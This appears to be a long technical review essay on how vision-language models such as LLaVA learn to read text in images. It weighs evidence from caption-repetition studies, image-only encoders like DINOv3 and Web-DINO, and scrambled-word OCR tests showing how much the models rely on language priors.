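The program found text in 54.6% of the images. The picture and caption shared at least one word in 664 million pairs, a third of all pairs and 61% of those with text in the picture. The paper's introduction puts this last share above 90%, but the published counts do not support that. Across the whole collection, 15.4% of caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30.5% if near matches are counted to allow for the program's spelling mistakes. The exact count misses words that the program misread, but it also includes coincidental matches, because the procedure does not exclude words like "of" and "the".

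LAION is an imperfect guide to the web because its compilers filtered it with OpenAI's CLIP, discarding every image-caption pair with a similarity score below 0.28. If CLIP gives high scores to captions that repeat the words in the picture, this filter will have increased their share. Lin and colleagues therefore ran the same count on CC12M, which was filtered with fixed rules instead of CLIP. There, 37.1% of images contained text, and 6.2% of caption words exactly matched words in the picture (16.8% with near matches). The match rate is well below LAION's, but parrot captions are clearly common in web data. OpenAI's own collection probably contained many millions of them.

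### What happens when the text is painted out

To see how much CLIP's scores depend on text in pictures, Lin and colleagues erased the text by filling it in from the surrounding pixels, then measured how far the similarity between picture and caption fell. As a control, they did the same to regions shaped like the text in other pictures. They used a smaller version of OpenAI's CLIP than the one in LLaVA.

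| Picture | Mean similarity to its caption |
|---|---|
| No text found | 0.322 |
| Contains text, unchanged | 0.336 |
| All text painted out | 0.297 |
| Control for this: random regions painted out | 0.326 |
| Only words shared with the caption painted out | 0.299 |
| Control for this: random regions painted out | 0.334 |

Painting out all the text lowered the score by 0.038, and the control lowered it by 0.010. The last two rows show that erasing only the words repeated in the caption lowered the score almost as much as erasing everything, while the matching control lowered it by just 0.002. CLIP's score therefore depended on the specific words shared by the picture and caption, so CLIP connected written words in images with the same words in typed text. This CLIP model had never trained on LAION, so it must have learned the connection from OpenAI's data.

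The filter may exaggerate the drop in LAION, because some pairs passed the threshold only because of the words in their images, and these will fall furthest when the words are erased. In CC12M, which has no such filter, erasing text lowered the mean over all images from 0.302 to 0.291. If only the 37% of images with text changed, their average drop was about 0.029, roughly three-quarters of the drop in LAION. The filter alone therefore doesn't explain the dependence on text, although Lin and colleagues report no random control for CC12M.

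### Training models with and without parrot captions

The results so far are correlations, but Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on subsets of three million and twelve million pairs, changing only the data. To test for reading, they rendered single words on plain backgrounds and measured each picture's similarity to the word it showed. In the CC12M version of the experiment, the average similarity was 0.186 for a model trained on random pairs, 0.121 for one trained only on pictures without text, and 0.220 for one trained only on pictures with text.

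They then trained a larger model on 107 million LAION images in which the program had found no text. It averaged 0.163 on rendered words, against 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, which was trained on almost four times as much data. A caption-trained encoder can therefore become fairly good at recognising objects while responding to words much more weakly than the other two models. This counts against the idea that models automatically learn to read as they gain general visual skill.

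However, average similarity is a poor measure of reading. It includes only the scores for the right words, not the wrong ones, and models can differ in how high they score pictures and captions in general. A model that gave 0.16 to the right word and 0.05 to every other would read perfectly. These averages show that training on text strengthens the response to words, but not how many words each model could identify.

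Another experiment comes closer to LLaVA's task. BLIP, an earlier vision-language model, learns to generate captions as well as match them, and it can answer questions. Lin and colleagues trained versions of BLIP on different sets of three million pairs, then tuned each one for question answering. The table shows each version's accuracy in percent. VQAv2 questions are mostly about objects and scenes, not text.

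| Training pairs | TextVQA | ST-VQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text in the picture | 13.7 | 9.3 | 71.2 |
| Text in the picture, but none of it in the caption | 14.0 | 9.8 | 71.1 |
| Random selection | 15.4 | 10.5 | 71.1 |
| Text in every picture | 19.1 | 12.7 | 68.9 |
| At least half the caption's words in the picture | 19.6 | 12.4 | 67.0 |

The second row is the most informative result in the study. That model was trained on three million pictures containing writing, but with captions that repeated none of the words the program had found. It answered questions about text hardly better than a model trained on pictures with almost no writing. If learning about shapes in general were enough to produce reading, those three million pictures should have helped, but pictures of writing helped only when the captions repeated the words.

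More repetition did not always help, though. TextVQA accuracy fell to 18.5% when every word of the caption had to appear in the picture, and the CLIP models did not improve steadily either. Lin and colleagues suggest that captions in these subsets are shorter, which would leave fewer words to learn from. Training on parrot captions can also produce an encoder that responds strongly to words and recognises almost nothing else. Among CLIP models trained on three million pairs with text in the picture, ImageNet accuracy was 19.3% when none of the caption's words appeared in the picture and 1.2% when all of them did.

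Lin and colleagues say they believe parrot captions are "the source of text spotting capacity instead of emergence", where emergence means the scale-related kind that Wei and colleagues described. Their experiments are weaker evidence against that kind of emergence than against the idea that nothing in the training data taught CLIP to read.

The conclusion is well supported for models trained on LAION, but applying it to LLaVA requires three more assumptions. First, OpenAI's captions have to resemble LAION's, which is likely but unverified. Second, a high similarity score has to reflect enough detail about letters for a model to transcribe them. Third, the BLIP results have to hold without tuning. Each BLIP model went through the question-answering data ten times before its test, so the scores show how well pre-training prepared it to learn to read, not what it could read zero-shot. Even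 the model pre-trained on pictures without text scored 13.7%, presumably through tuning and guessing.

### Whether frequency in the data predicts performance

If CLIP learned to read from its captions, its reading should fit a more general pattern in which the model does well on what appeared often in its training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, looked for this pattern in ten CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. They took 4,029 concepts, such as object classes and the nouns in test captions, from 27 evaluation datasets. For each concept, they counted the training pairs in which it appeared in both the caption and the image, using an image-tagging model to check the images.

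Across model sizes, datasets and tasks, performance on a concept followed a log-linear trend,

performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(frequency),

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples brings the same improvement as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Each equal step in accuracy therefore requires ten times the data.

Models may do better on frequent concepts only because the training data has more pictures of them that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a set of 200 million LAION pairs. A CLIP model trained on the remainder did substantially worse overall, but it still did better on more frequent concepts. The same trend held for a model trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures and captions. They conclude that much of what is called zero-shot performance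 comes from concepts that were in the training data.

They did not test OCR. Their CLIP evaluations cover objects, scenes, actions, textures and satellite images, but none of the datasets requires reading. It isn't obvious how to extend the result to reading, because the relevant unit of text could be a word or a letter. If CLIP learns whole words, its accuracy should fall for rare words and collapse for new ones. If it learns letters, rare words should cause little trouble, because all 26 letters are extremely common. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP also handles unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts consistently well, so it may be able to read a word it has never seen.

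Lin and colleagues rendered words from a list of the 400,000 most common in LAION's captions, and both CLIP and OpenCLIP gave slightly higher scores to the less frequent ones. Rare words tend to be longer and more distinctive, which may explain the difference. But if CLIP had memorised the appearance of each word separately, the common words should have scored higher. Parrot captions may have taught CLIP something about spelling that carries over from one word to another.

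Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in the four web collections they compared correlate strongly with one another (0.63 to 0.97), despite large differences in size and filtering. This makes LAION a more reasonable stand-in for OpenAI's data, at least for objects. They also note that the captions in CC3M, the source of LLaVA's stage 1 data, contain no proper nouns, so a caption might mention a shop but not its name. Since names make up much of the writing on signs, covers and labels, LLaVA's own captions probably taught it less about reading than LAION's would have. This supports the remark that its training data "rarely covered" text, and makes CLIP's data a more likely source of its ability to read.

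Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, looked for traces of caption statistics in a LLaVA-style model. They measured how much more often two words occur together in LAION-400M captions than they would by chance:

PMI(c₁, c₂) = log [ p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁) · p(c₂)) ].

They then trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on top of a CLIP model that had learned from those same captions. For each TextVQA question, they averaged this measure over the word pairs in the question and answer, and the average correlated with accuracy at r = 0.70.

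This correlation connects captions to answers about text, but it could also arise because words that often occur together are easier for a language model to guess. Qu and Xie found such a bias in LLaVA, which tends to answer "Yes" when a question mentions things that commonly occur together, whether or not that is correct. LLaVA-1.5 had also been trained on questions about book covers. The encoder swap may be more useful than the correlation, because repeating it with the text-free CLIP that Lin and colleagues released would test whether a LLaVA-style model can read without parrot captions.

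### An "emergent" gain from pictures that contain text

*MultiModal Code-Switching* (2026), an August paper about training the projector, shows how easily an ability can look untrained. Its method takes a detailed caption, finds a phrase that names an object, and replaces the phrase with the image vectors for that object. The model then has to continue the sentence and also reproduce the missing phrase. The loss for the second task is

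−log p(phrase | preceding text, image vectors of the object).

Models trained this way did better on reading tests than models trained on the same pictures with ordinary captions. On OCRBench, the gain was 1.9 to 3.6 percentage points across four combinations of encoder and language model. The paper calls this an "emergent capability", on the grounds that pre-training included no dedicated OCR data.

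Its own explanation, however, is mainly incidental supervision. The researchers had Gemini examine 500 randomly chosen object crops from each of their six image sources, and it found legible text in 10.0% to 30.8% of them, depending on the source. The full dataset has 5.1 million objects, so between about half a million and 1.6 million of them probably carry text. The phrases came from captions by Qwen3-VL, a recent model that can read text. One phrase describes a white mug labelled "O.CO", and to produce it from the picture, the model being trained has to transcribe the label.

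After pre-training, every model also trained on reading tasks in the 779,000-example LLaVA-NeXT dataset. These tasks include OCR-VQA, DocVQA, questions about charts, and SynthDoG-EN, a set of artificial document pages made for training OCR. The comparison models had the same tuning, so it cannot explain the difference between them. But the "emergent" gain was a small improvement in models that had explicit training in reading and already scored between 44.7% and 58.8%.

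An ablation fits the simpler explanation. When the researchers removed the loss for reproducing the phrase, the OCRBench score of their smallest model fell from 47.6% to 43.8%, slightly below the 44.7% of the model trained on ordinary captions. So the improvement depended on training the model to name what was in the crop. The paper also suggests that better alignment between objects and words may carry over to text in general. Training without the crops that contain text would distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper reports no such experiment.

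### What captions leave unexplained

Even if captions taught CLIP to connect painted words with typed ones, half of that connection is in the text encoder, which LLaVA does not use. LLaVA also has to write the word out without a list of candidates, and there are almost twelve million possible five-letter strings. The link between CLIP's image vectors and Vicuna's vocabulary had to form during LLaVA's own training, from captions without names and GPT-4 samples that hardly mentioned writing.

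This is a fair reply to the caption account, and it identifies something that might deserve to be called emergent. Studies of newer models suggest that generating text from images is a distinct step with its own mechanism. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on original pictures and on copies with the text removed to find where information about text enters the language model. In models with a single projector, such as LLaVA, the effect peaks in the early layers, between 6% and 25% of the way through. Most of the difference often lies along very few directions, and in one case a single direction accounts for 72.9% of the variation.

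Huangfu and colleagues found that a model's attention heads for copying text also transcribe text in images. They then tested what information those heads carry, using pairs of images that differed in one character. While the model processed one image, they left each head's attention pattern alone and replaced only the content it took from that character's position with the content from the other image. This shifted the model's output towards the other character by 4.5 on its internal scoring scale, compared with 0.7 for randomly chosen heads. The heads therefore carry information about which character is at a given position, not just the general topic of the text.

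In contrast to Huangfu and colleagues, an earlier study, *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025), describes heads for reading images that are functionally distinct from the ones that retrieve text. It tested the retrieval of short hidden strings, whereas Huangfu and colleagues tested full transcription, which may account for some of the disagreement. If the heads are largely shared, a language model already has most of what it needs for transcription and lacks only suitable image vectors, but if they are separate, training on images must have created the image-reading heads. Huangfu and colleagues also compared models before and after specialised OCR training and found that between 17 and 20 of the top 20 heads stayed the same. But the models could already read before that training, so the comparison cannot show whether the heads would transcribe images in a model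 with no earlier training on text in images.

LLaVA's ability to reproduce word order may also not have come from captions. Lin and colleagues suspect that CLIP treats text much like an unordered collection of words. Its matching loss does little to discourage this, since the right words in any order are usually enough to identify a caption. Yet LLaVA reproduced the 20-word sentence on the chicken-nugget meme in the correct order. CLIP's grid preserves the position of each square, so Vicuna could have taken the order from there. It could equally have recognised a few words and arranged them into the most likely sentence.

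## Whether image-only training is enough to learn written words

If CLIP learned to read from captions, an encoder trained without captions should give a language model little information about the text in an image. Such encoders are trained by self-supervision, which derives the training targets from the images themselves. In the DINO family, a student network processes one crop of an image and learns to match the output of a teacher network that processes another crop. The teacher is a running average of the student's earlier versions. The student also learns to predict the teacher's vectors for image patches hidden from it.

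This procedure pairs no text with the images, but it could still reward sensitivity to writing. Suppose one crop of a street photograph contains a sign reading "coffee" and another contains people holding cups. The outputs for the two crops have to match, so a feature that distinguishes the coffee sign from a pharmacy sign would help to match them.

### CLIP and DINO on the same two billion images

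CLIP did better on text in older comparisons, but its developers had also used far more images, and more varied ones. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by using the same two billion image-text pairs from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP's data. They trained CLIP models on the pairs and DINO-type models, which they call Web-DINO, on the images alone.

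To test an encoder, the researchers froze it and joined it to Llama-3 8B through a small projector. They then tuned the projector and the language model on Cambrian-7M, a large set of instruction examples that includes questions about documents, charts and other text. Because everything after the encoder had the same training, the scores show how much usable information about text each encoder provides, but they can't show that a model reads without being taught to, since every model in the study was explicitly trained to read.

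The table gives scores in percent after one pass over the two billion images, at 224 pixels. The averages cover ChartQA (questions about charts), OCRBench, TextVQA and DocVQA.

| Encoder size (parameters) | Web-DINO, average | CLIP, average | Web-DINO, OCRBench | CLIP, OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 23.3 | 36.5 | 9.4 | 34.6 |
| 2 billion | 26.8 | 36.1 | 15.6 | 32.9 |
| 3 billion | 28.3 | 36.8 | 17.1 | 34.4 |
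| 5 billion | 30.2 | 34.9 | 22.1 | 32.2 |
| 7 billion | 31.4 | 35.3 | 23.6 | 32.1 |

CLIP does not improve with size here, while Web-DINO improves with each increase. But the largest Web-DINO still scores well below the smallest CLIP.

Fan and colleagues report that longer training brought the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO level with a CLIP model of the same size on the text tests. As they increased the number of images it processed, counting repeats, from one billion to eight billion, its OCRBench score rose from 15.2% to 36.4%, gaining six to eight points with each doubling. Its average across the text tests reached 39.4%. SigLIP, a much smaller encoder trained on 45 billion image-caption samples, averaged 39.5% in the same set-up.

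### Which pictures made the difference

Web images often contain writing, and Fan and colleagues suspected that Web-DINO's ability came from this writing. They used SmolVLM2, a small vision-language model, to check each image for readable text. It classified 50.3% of the collection as containing text, close to the share that Lin and colleagues found in LAION. A stricter filter kept only charts, tables and documents, about 26 million images or 1.3% of the collection.

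They trained 2-billion-parameter encoders on each selection for two billion image presentations, so each chart or document appeared about 77 times. The last row of the table shows an encoder of the same size trained only on ImageNet, whose 1.3 million pictures are mostly of single objects.

| Encoder and training images | Average | ChartQA | OCRBench | TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
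| CLIP, all images with captions | 36.1 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 |
| Web-DINO, all images | 26.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 |
| Web-DINO, images with text | 33.2 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents | 40.4 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 |
| DINO-type, ImageNet only | 20.6 | 18.6 | 4.4 | 45.6 | 14.0 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because the method, encoder size and number of presentations are the same. Dropping the pictures without text, which left half the set, raised the OCRBench score from 15.6% to 27.3%.

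The encoder trained on charts and documents beat CLIP by 4.3 points on average, but the gain comes from ChartQA and DocVQA, which test the kinds of images the filter selected. The two are level on TextVQA, and CLIP is ahead on OCRBench. CLIP's training data was not filtered this way, and a CLIP model trained on captioned charts might well have improved too. The result shows that the choice of images can matter as much as the captions, but it does not show that image-only training is better than training with captions for learning to read.

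The ImageNet encoder had the same tuning as the others, including the reading tasks, but still scored 4.4% on OCRBench, so tuning cannot make up for an encoder that supplies almost no letter information. Yet the same model scored 45.6% on TextVQA. Most of a TextVQA score in this study therefore seems to require very little reading by the encoder, so OCRBench is the better guide to reading ability.

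Low resolution does not explain why encoders trained on pictures of objects fail to read text. DINOv2, an earlier image-only encoder, learned from 142 million images chosen to resemble standard vision datasets of objects, landmarks and street scenes. It scored 5.5% on OCRBench at 224 pixels and 5.1% at 518. The largest Web-DINO improved from 36.4% to 45.7% between the same two resolutions, after a short adaptation to larger images.

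The missing experiment is to train Web-DINO on billions of web images with the writing removed. ImageNet is not a substitute, because it differs from web data in size and variety as well as in text. Words also had some indirect influence on the image-only models. The encoders trained without captions, but captions helped determine which images they trained on, because MetaCLIP followed CLIP's procedure of selecting image-text pairs by their captions. The filters also relied on a model that can read.

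### Word meaning from pictures alone

Connecting a written word with its meaning is a different task from supplying letter shapes to a language model. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) looks for this connection between word and meaning in 14 encoders, including four from DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2.

They rendered 1,481 words and names and 80 invented words on the same 96 photographs, none of which contained text, varying the font, size, colour and position. Each picture had a control with a scrambled patch in place of the letters. To make the patch, they randomised the phases of the lettering's Fourier transform, which destroys the letters but leaves a texture of similar overall contrast. Write f(x) for the encoder's summary vector for image x. The response to word w is then

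r(w) = (1/96) Σₛ [ f(photograph s with w) − f(photograph s with scrambled w) ],

and the word's direction is

τ(w) = r(w) − (average of r over all 1,561 words).

The first subtraction removes the photograph and the effect of having something printed on it. The second removes what all words have in common. In the largest DINOv2 model, this common part accounts for 93% of the response's squared length, so the vector mostly indicates that writing is present and contains little information about which word it is. In CLIP-B, a small version of OpenAI's CLIP, the common part is 27%.

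Gjølbye and colleagues then ranked the other 1,560 words by the cosine similarity of their directions. They checked whether, for instance, a country's capital was among the country's ten nearest neighbours. For 384 common nouns, they also counted how many of the ten nearest nouns belonged to the same category, such as animals or food. The table shows the results in percent.

| Encoder | Capital in top ten | Synonym in top ten | One-letter variant in top ten | Nearest nouns in same category |
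|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B (6.7 billion parameters) | 60 | 10 | 62 | 30.8 |
| DINOv3-H (0.8 billion) | 60 | 6 | 61 | 26.9 |
| DINOv3-L (0.3 billion) | 12 | 1 | 82 | 22.3 |
| DINOv3-B (0.09 billion) | 0 | 0 | 65 | 19.4 |
| Web-DINO-1B | 0 | 1 | 55 | 18.7 |
| DINOv2-G (1.1 billion) | 0 | 1 | 37 | 18.1 |
| CLIP-B, trained with captions | 55 | 20 | 85 | 29.7 |
| SigLIP2-B, trained with captions | 18 | 6 | 95 | 31.8 |
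| Untrained network | 2 | 1 | 33 | 18.3 |
| Chance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The two largest DINOv3 models put the capital near the country about as often as CLIP-B does. The difference between 60% and 55% is only three of the 60 countries tested, too few to rank the models. In DINOv3-H, the nearest word to "germany" is "berlin", followed by "vienna" and "edelweiss". In the largest DINOv2, the nearest words are "meatloaf", "gatorade" and "heineken".

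Related words often share letters, so shared spelling could explain why a model groups them together. Gjølbye and colleagues excluded pairs with a common stem and checked that the remaining pairs overlapped in spelling barely more than random pairs of similar length. They also sorted the nouns into four groups by spelling, each with equal numbers from every category. When a noun's neighbours had to come from its own spelling group, the two large DINOv3 models still grouped nouns by meaning better than an untrained network did.

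The untrained network finds a third of the one-letter variants because pictures of "torch" and "touch" share most of their pixels, so it provides a baseline for visual resemblance. Appearance also influences trained encoders more than meaning does. In 150 trios such as "torch", "flashlight" and "touch", DINOv3-7B placed the synonym closer to the first word than the lookalike only 17 times, and CLIP-B only 13 times. Language models that received the words as text did so at least 118 times.

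### From the word to the thing

The most important result for LLaVA comes from comparing printed words with photographs. Gjølbye and colleagues took 200 ImageNet classes with one-word names, such as "tiger", and averaged the encoder's vectors over each class's photographs. They then compared the directions of the printed name and the photographs, without fitting a mapping between them.

In DINOv3-H, the average cosine similarity between a written name and photographs of its class was 0.234, almost the same as CLIP-B's 0.237. DINOv3-H ranked the right class first out of 1,000 for more than half the names, though CLIP-B placed it in the top ten more often (86% against 65%). The similarity in DINOv3-H was still 0.230 with only photographs in which no text was detected, which suggests that writing in the photographs did not produce the match.

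This changes part of the argument about how joining two models could produce one that reads. That argument needed the encoder to give the painted word "coffee" a vector close to its vector for a cup of coffee, and captions looked like the only plausible cause. DINOv3-H has such connections even though it was trained without captions, so pictures alone can produce them. The connections may come from words that appear beside the things they name, or from several words that appear in the same picture. Gjølbye and colleagues leave the source open but note that DINOv3's images come mainly from public Instagram posts, where text in the images could supply both kinds of pairing.

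Fine-tuning on captioned photographs did not produce the same structure when every photograph with detected text was removed. The researchers tested this on ten of the image-only encoders. Synonym retrieval in DINOv3-H rose from about 2% to 11%, measured with four renderings per word instead of 96, but the other nine models barely changed. Although the training was short, at no more than three passes over 461,000 captions, it seems to have strengthened existing connections and created few new ones.

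### Emergence with scale, or distillation

From smallest to largest, the DINOv3 models in the table score 0%, 12%, 60% and 60% on capital retrieval. This looks like emergence in the sense of an ability that appears as models get larger.

However, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that only the 7-billion-parameter model learned from scratch. The smaller ones learned by distillation, which trains a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a large, fixed teacher. The series is therefore much better evidence of how large a student must be to acquire the teacher's grasp of written words than of how large a model must be to develop it without a teacher. Trained alone on the same images, DINOv3-H might have learned anywhere from none to all of what it learned about words with its teacher.

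Web-DINO-1B and DINOv2-G, which did learn directly, are both larger than DINOv3-H but show no such structure, so size alone is not sufficient. They were also trained on different images, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. Gjølbye and colleagues did not test the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO or the versions trained on text-rich images, which would have been the most informative additions.

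The jump also depends on the measure. Capital retrieval counts only whether the partner ranks in the top ten, so a gradual improvement from rank 500 to rank 11 would score zero throughout. The share of neighbouring nouns in the same category has no such threshold for each pair, and it rises steadily across the four models, from 19.4% to 30.8%.

DINOv3-H matches words to photographs about twice as well as the larger model it learned from (0.234 against 0.120). If the ability simply grew with size, the larger model would score higher. Gjølbye and colleagues say they can't explain the result.

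The case for calling the ability emergent is stronger if "emergent" means that the model wasn't trained for it. DINOv3's developers did not set out to teach it about words, and no stage of its training included transcripts or captions.

### Where captions still help

Siméoni and colleagues, who developed DINOv3, were less impressed with its ability to recognize writing. They compared it with DINOv2 and with PE-core, a strong caption-trained encoder, on six classification datasets that involve some character recognition. The scores are percentages.

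| Dataset | DINOv2 | DINOv3-7B | PE-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 78.2 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| Logos (Logo-2K+) | 52.9 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| Logos (FlickrLogos-32) | 83.6 | 86.3 | 99.0 |
| Retail products (RP2K) | 91.4 | 94.7 | 93.1 |
| Retail products (Products-10K) | 70.8 | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| Retail products (SOProducts) | 57.6 | 65.2 | 80.7 |

DINOv3 scores higher than its predecessor on all six datasets, by 33 points on one set of logos, but PE-core beats it on five of them. Siméoni and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the lack of image-text pairs, without which a model "has a much harder time learning glyph associations". This is an interpretation, since the two encoders differ in more than whether they were trained with captions. The datasets are also an imperfect test of reading, because a model can identify many logos and traffic signs by colour and shape alone.

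The two sets of findings about DINOv3 are compatible because they compare it with different models. Gjølbye and colleagues found that DINOv3-7B, which was trained only on images, matched CLIP-B, a caption-trained model from 2021. DINOv3-7B is almost 80 times larger than CLIP-B's image encoder, which has about 86 million parameters. The other findings compare DINOv3 with PE-core, a much stronger model than CLIP-B.

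Other small-scale comparisons also favour training with captions. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO encoders of the same size on the same 10 million images. The two were about equally good at recognising ImageNet objects (65.8% and 66.4%). On multiple-choice questions from OCR-VQA and TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 47.5% with the CLIP encoder and 40.0% with the DINO encoder. On documents and charts it scored 33% with either, but at 224 pixels neither encoder could have read much of a page.

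*MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), a paper about encoders for documents, reports more mixed results. It pairs several frozen encoders with the same small language model and uses the same tuning for each. CLIP-B beats DINOv3-B on OCRBench (10.6% against 3.9%) but loses to it on DocVQA (20.1% against 26.5%). SAM-B, the encoder from a model trained to outline objects rather than on captions, beats both, with 21.9% on OCRBench and 37.8% on DocVQA. Differences in the encoders' resolution may explain much of this. But the SAM-B result fits the view that a language model trained to read can use letter shapes from an encoder that never learned what any word means.

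### What this leaves of the two accounts

An encoder can learn about written words without captions. Web-DINO provides usable letter information without them, and DINOv3 connects words with their meanings. The caption account still holds almost entirely for CLIP, which learned only by matching pictures with captions. Evidence that other encoders can learn another way does not show that CLIP did.

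The small size of LLaVA's encoder also makes captions by far the more likely source of its knowledge of written words. The encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters, like DINOv3-L, which found 12% of capitals even though its training used a teacher more than 20 times its size and 1.7 billion selected images. CLIP-B found 55% with less than a third as many parameters.

Lin and colleagues found that training on three million pictures containing writing taught models almost nothing about reading when the captions did not repeat the words. This does not contradict the Web-DINO results, because Lin and colleagues used a different training task and about a thousandth as many images. Their finding suggests that models learn to read much faster when captions repeat the words in the pictures.

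These results give more support to the account based on joining two general models. They show that encoders can learn about words from a task with no reading, labels or captions. But they don't show that such encoders learned about writing from shapes in general. Every image-only encoder that did well had trained on many pictures with text in them, the ones trained mainly on objects failed, and raising the share of text raised the scores. A picture of a tiger with "tiger" printed under it also provides incidental supervision, since the label is part of the picture.

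Neither line of work reproduces what LLaVA's developers reported. Fan and colleagues tuned their language models on reading tasks, and Gjølbye and colleagues compared vectors for single words, averaged over 96 renderings, without producing any text. The closest equivalent would be to replace CLIP in the original LLaVA with the largest Web-DINO or DINOv3-H, keep LLaVA's training data, and ask the resulting model to read a sign.

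## Whether the models read characters or guess words

A language model can often guess a word from only some of its letters. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a seven-letter word, and the model can make out an M at the start, a double s in the middle and "ge" at the end. Only two common English words fit, "message" and "massage", and "message" is the more likely. The third account explains LLaVA's result mainly by this kind of guessing. If that account is right, a model can score high on real words without reading every letter.

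A simple formula shows when guessing matters. For any candidate string w,

p(w | image) ∝ p(image | w) · p(w),

where the first factor measures how well w fits the pixels and the second is the language prior. A sharp image fits only one string, so the prior hardly matters. A blurred image fits several strings about equally well, and then the prior decides. In ordinary text it usually favours the right answer, but for a misspelled or meaningless word it favours a wrong one. Researchers therefore test for guessing by showing models text that knowledge of the language can't help with.

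### Scrambled dictionary words

Yuliang Liu and colleagues made two sets of 3,000 images for OCRBench. One set showed words from the IIIT5K dictionary, and the other showed the same words with their letters in random order. In one example, a model recognised "Message" but misread the scrambled version, "egaesMs". The table gives the percentage of words each model got right.

| Model | Real words | Scrambled words | Fall in points |
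|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.3 | 15.2 | 70.1 |
| BLIP-2 | 82.6 | 13.0 | 69.6 |
| BLIVA | 89.4 | 20.4 | 69.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 89.7 | 25.3 | 64.4 |
| LLaVAR | 86.5 | 36.2 | 50.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 92.3 | 44.7 | 47.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 93.9 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| Monkey | 95.5 | 56.5 | 39.0 |
| Supervised recogniser | 100.0 | 95.4 | 4.6 |

The average accuracy of the eight general models fell from 89.4% to 32.4%. They lost almost two-thirds of their correct answers, while the supervised recogniser lost less than a twentieth.

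These results show that the models depend heavily on words being familiar, but they don't rule out that the models can read letters. LLaVA-1.5 got about 456 scrambled words right. Guessing the order of six known letters, all different, has a one in 720 chance of success, so LLaVA-1.5 must have taken both the letters and their order from many of the images.

Scoring whole words also makes partial reading look like almost no reading. If a model identifies each letter independently with probability q, it gets a string of L letters right with probability

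q^L.

For six-letter strings, a score of 15.2% corresponds to identifying about 73% of the letters, and 95.4% corresponds to about 99%. To score 85.3% on real words without help from vocabulary, LLaVA-1.5 would need to identify about 97% of the letters. The difference between 73% and 97% is only a rough estimate of how much familiarity with words contributes, because errors on neighbouring letters are unlikely to be independent.

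Yuliang Liu and colleagues conclude that these models "primarily rely on semantic understanding to recognize words". The experiment does not establish this, because scrambling a word removes its familiar appearance and spelling as well as its meaning. CLIP may represent a common printed word as a whole and have no such representation of its scrambled form. Or it may pass on a few letters that the language model completes. Both would produce high scores on real words and low scores on scrambled ones, so the test cannot distinguish the account based on joining two general models from the one based on guessing.

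LLaVAR and LLaVA-1.5 are almost level on real words, but LLaVAR gets more than twice as many scrambled words right. LLaVAR learned to reproduce OCR transcripts, whereas LLaVA-1.5 learned from questions about book covers, where knowing likely titles and names helps. Practice in copying text is a plausible reason for the gap, though the models differ in other ways too.

This test did not include the original LLaVA. BLIP-2 and mPLUG-Owl are the closest substitutes, because neither had tuning data meant to teach reading. On scrambled words, BLIP-2 scored 13.0% and mPLUG-Owl scored 44.7%, which is too wide a range to predict LLaVA's score.

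### Systems built for OCR

A model trained specifically for OCR still depends on language. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page into a small number of image vectors and then uses a language model to write out the text from them. Its Tiny mode compresses the page most, while Small and Base keep more vectors and work at higher resolution.

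They took the text of 112 English pages, altered it in several ways and rendered each version as a clean image. In one version they replaced important words with absurd ones, such as "breadboxed" for "published". In others they swapped two letters within some words or shuffled all of a word's letters. The last version contained only random strings of 2 to 10 letters in mixed upper and lower case. The table shows OCR precision in percent.

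| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Absurd words in place of important ones | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1 | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Random strings throughout | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

The absurd words lowered Tiny's score by 11 points and Base's by less than one. The formula predicts this, since the prior should matter most when the image provides the least information. If precision counts whole words, failing on every shuffled word would lower it by about 10 points. Tiny lost slightly more than that, so it probably failed on nearly all the shuffled words and on some of their neighbours. Base lost about four points, so it probably got more than half of the shuffled words right.

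Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from hallucinated language rather than visual recognition. Some of their examples support this, such as the system writing "already" when the page read "ayreadl". But other examples show more reading than the scores suggest. For the random string "pWxZCks" the system wrote "piwZckus", which contains six of the seven letters in the right order, ignoring case. It left out the x and added two vowels, which make the string easier to pronounce. A whole-word score would give no credit for this, and would also penalise confusing capitals with small letters, although W and w or Z and z differ mainly in size.

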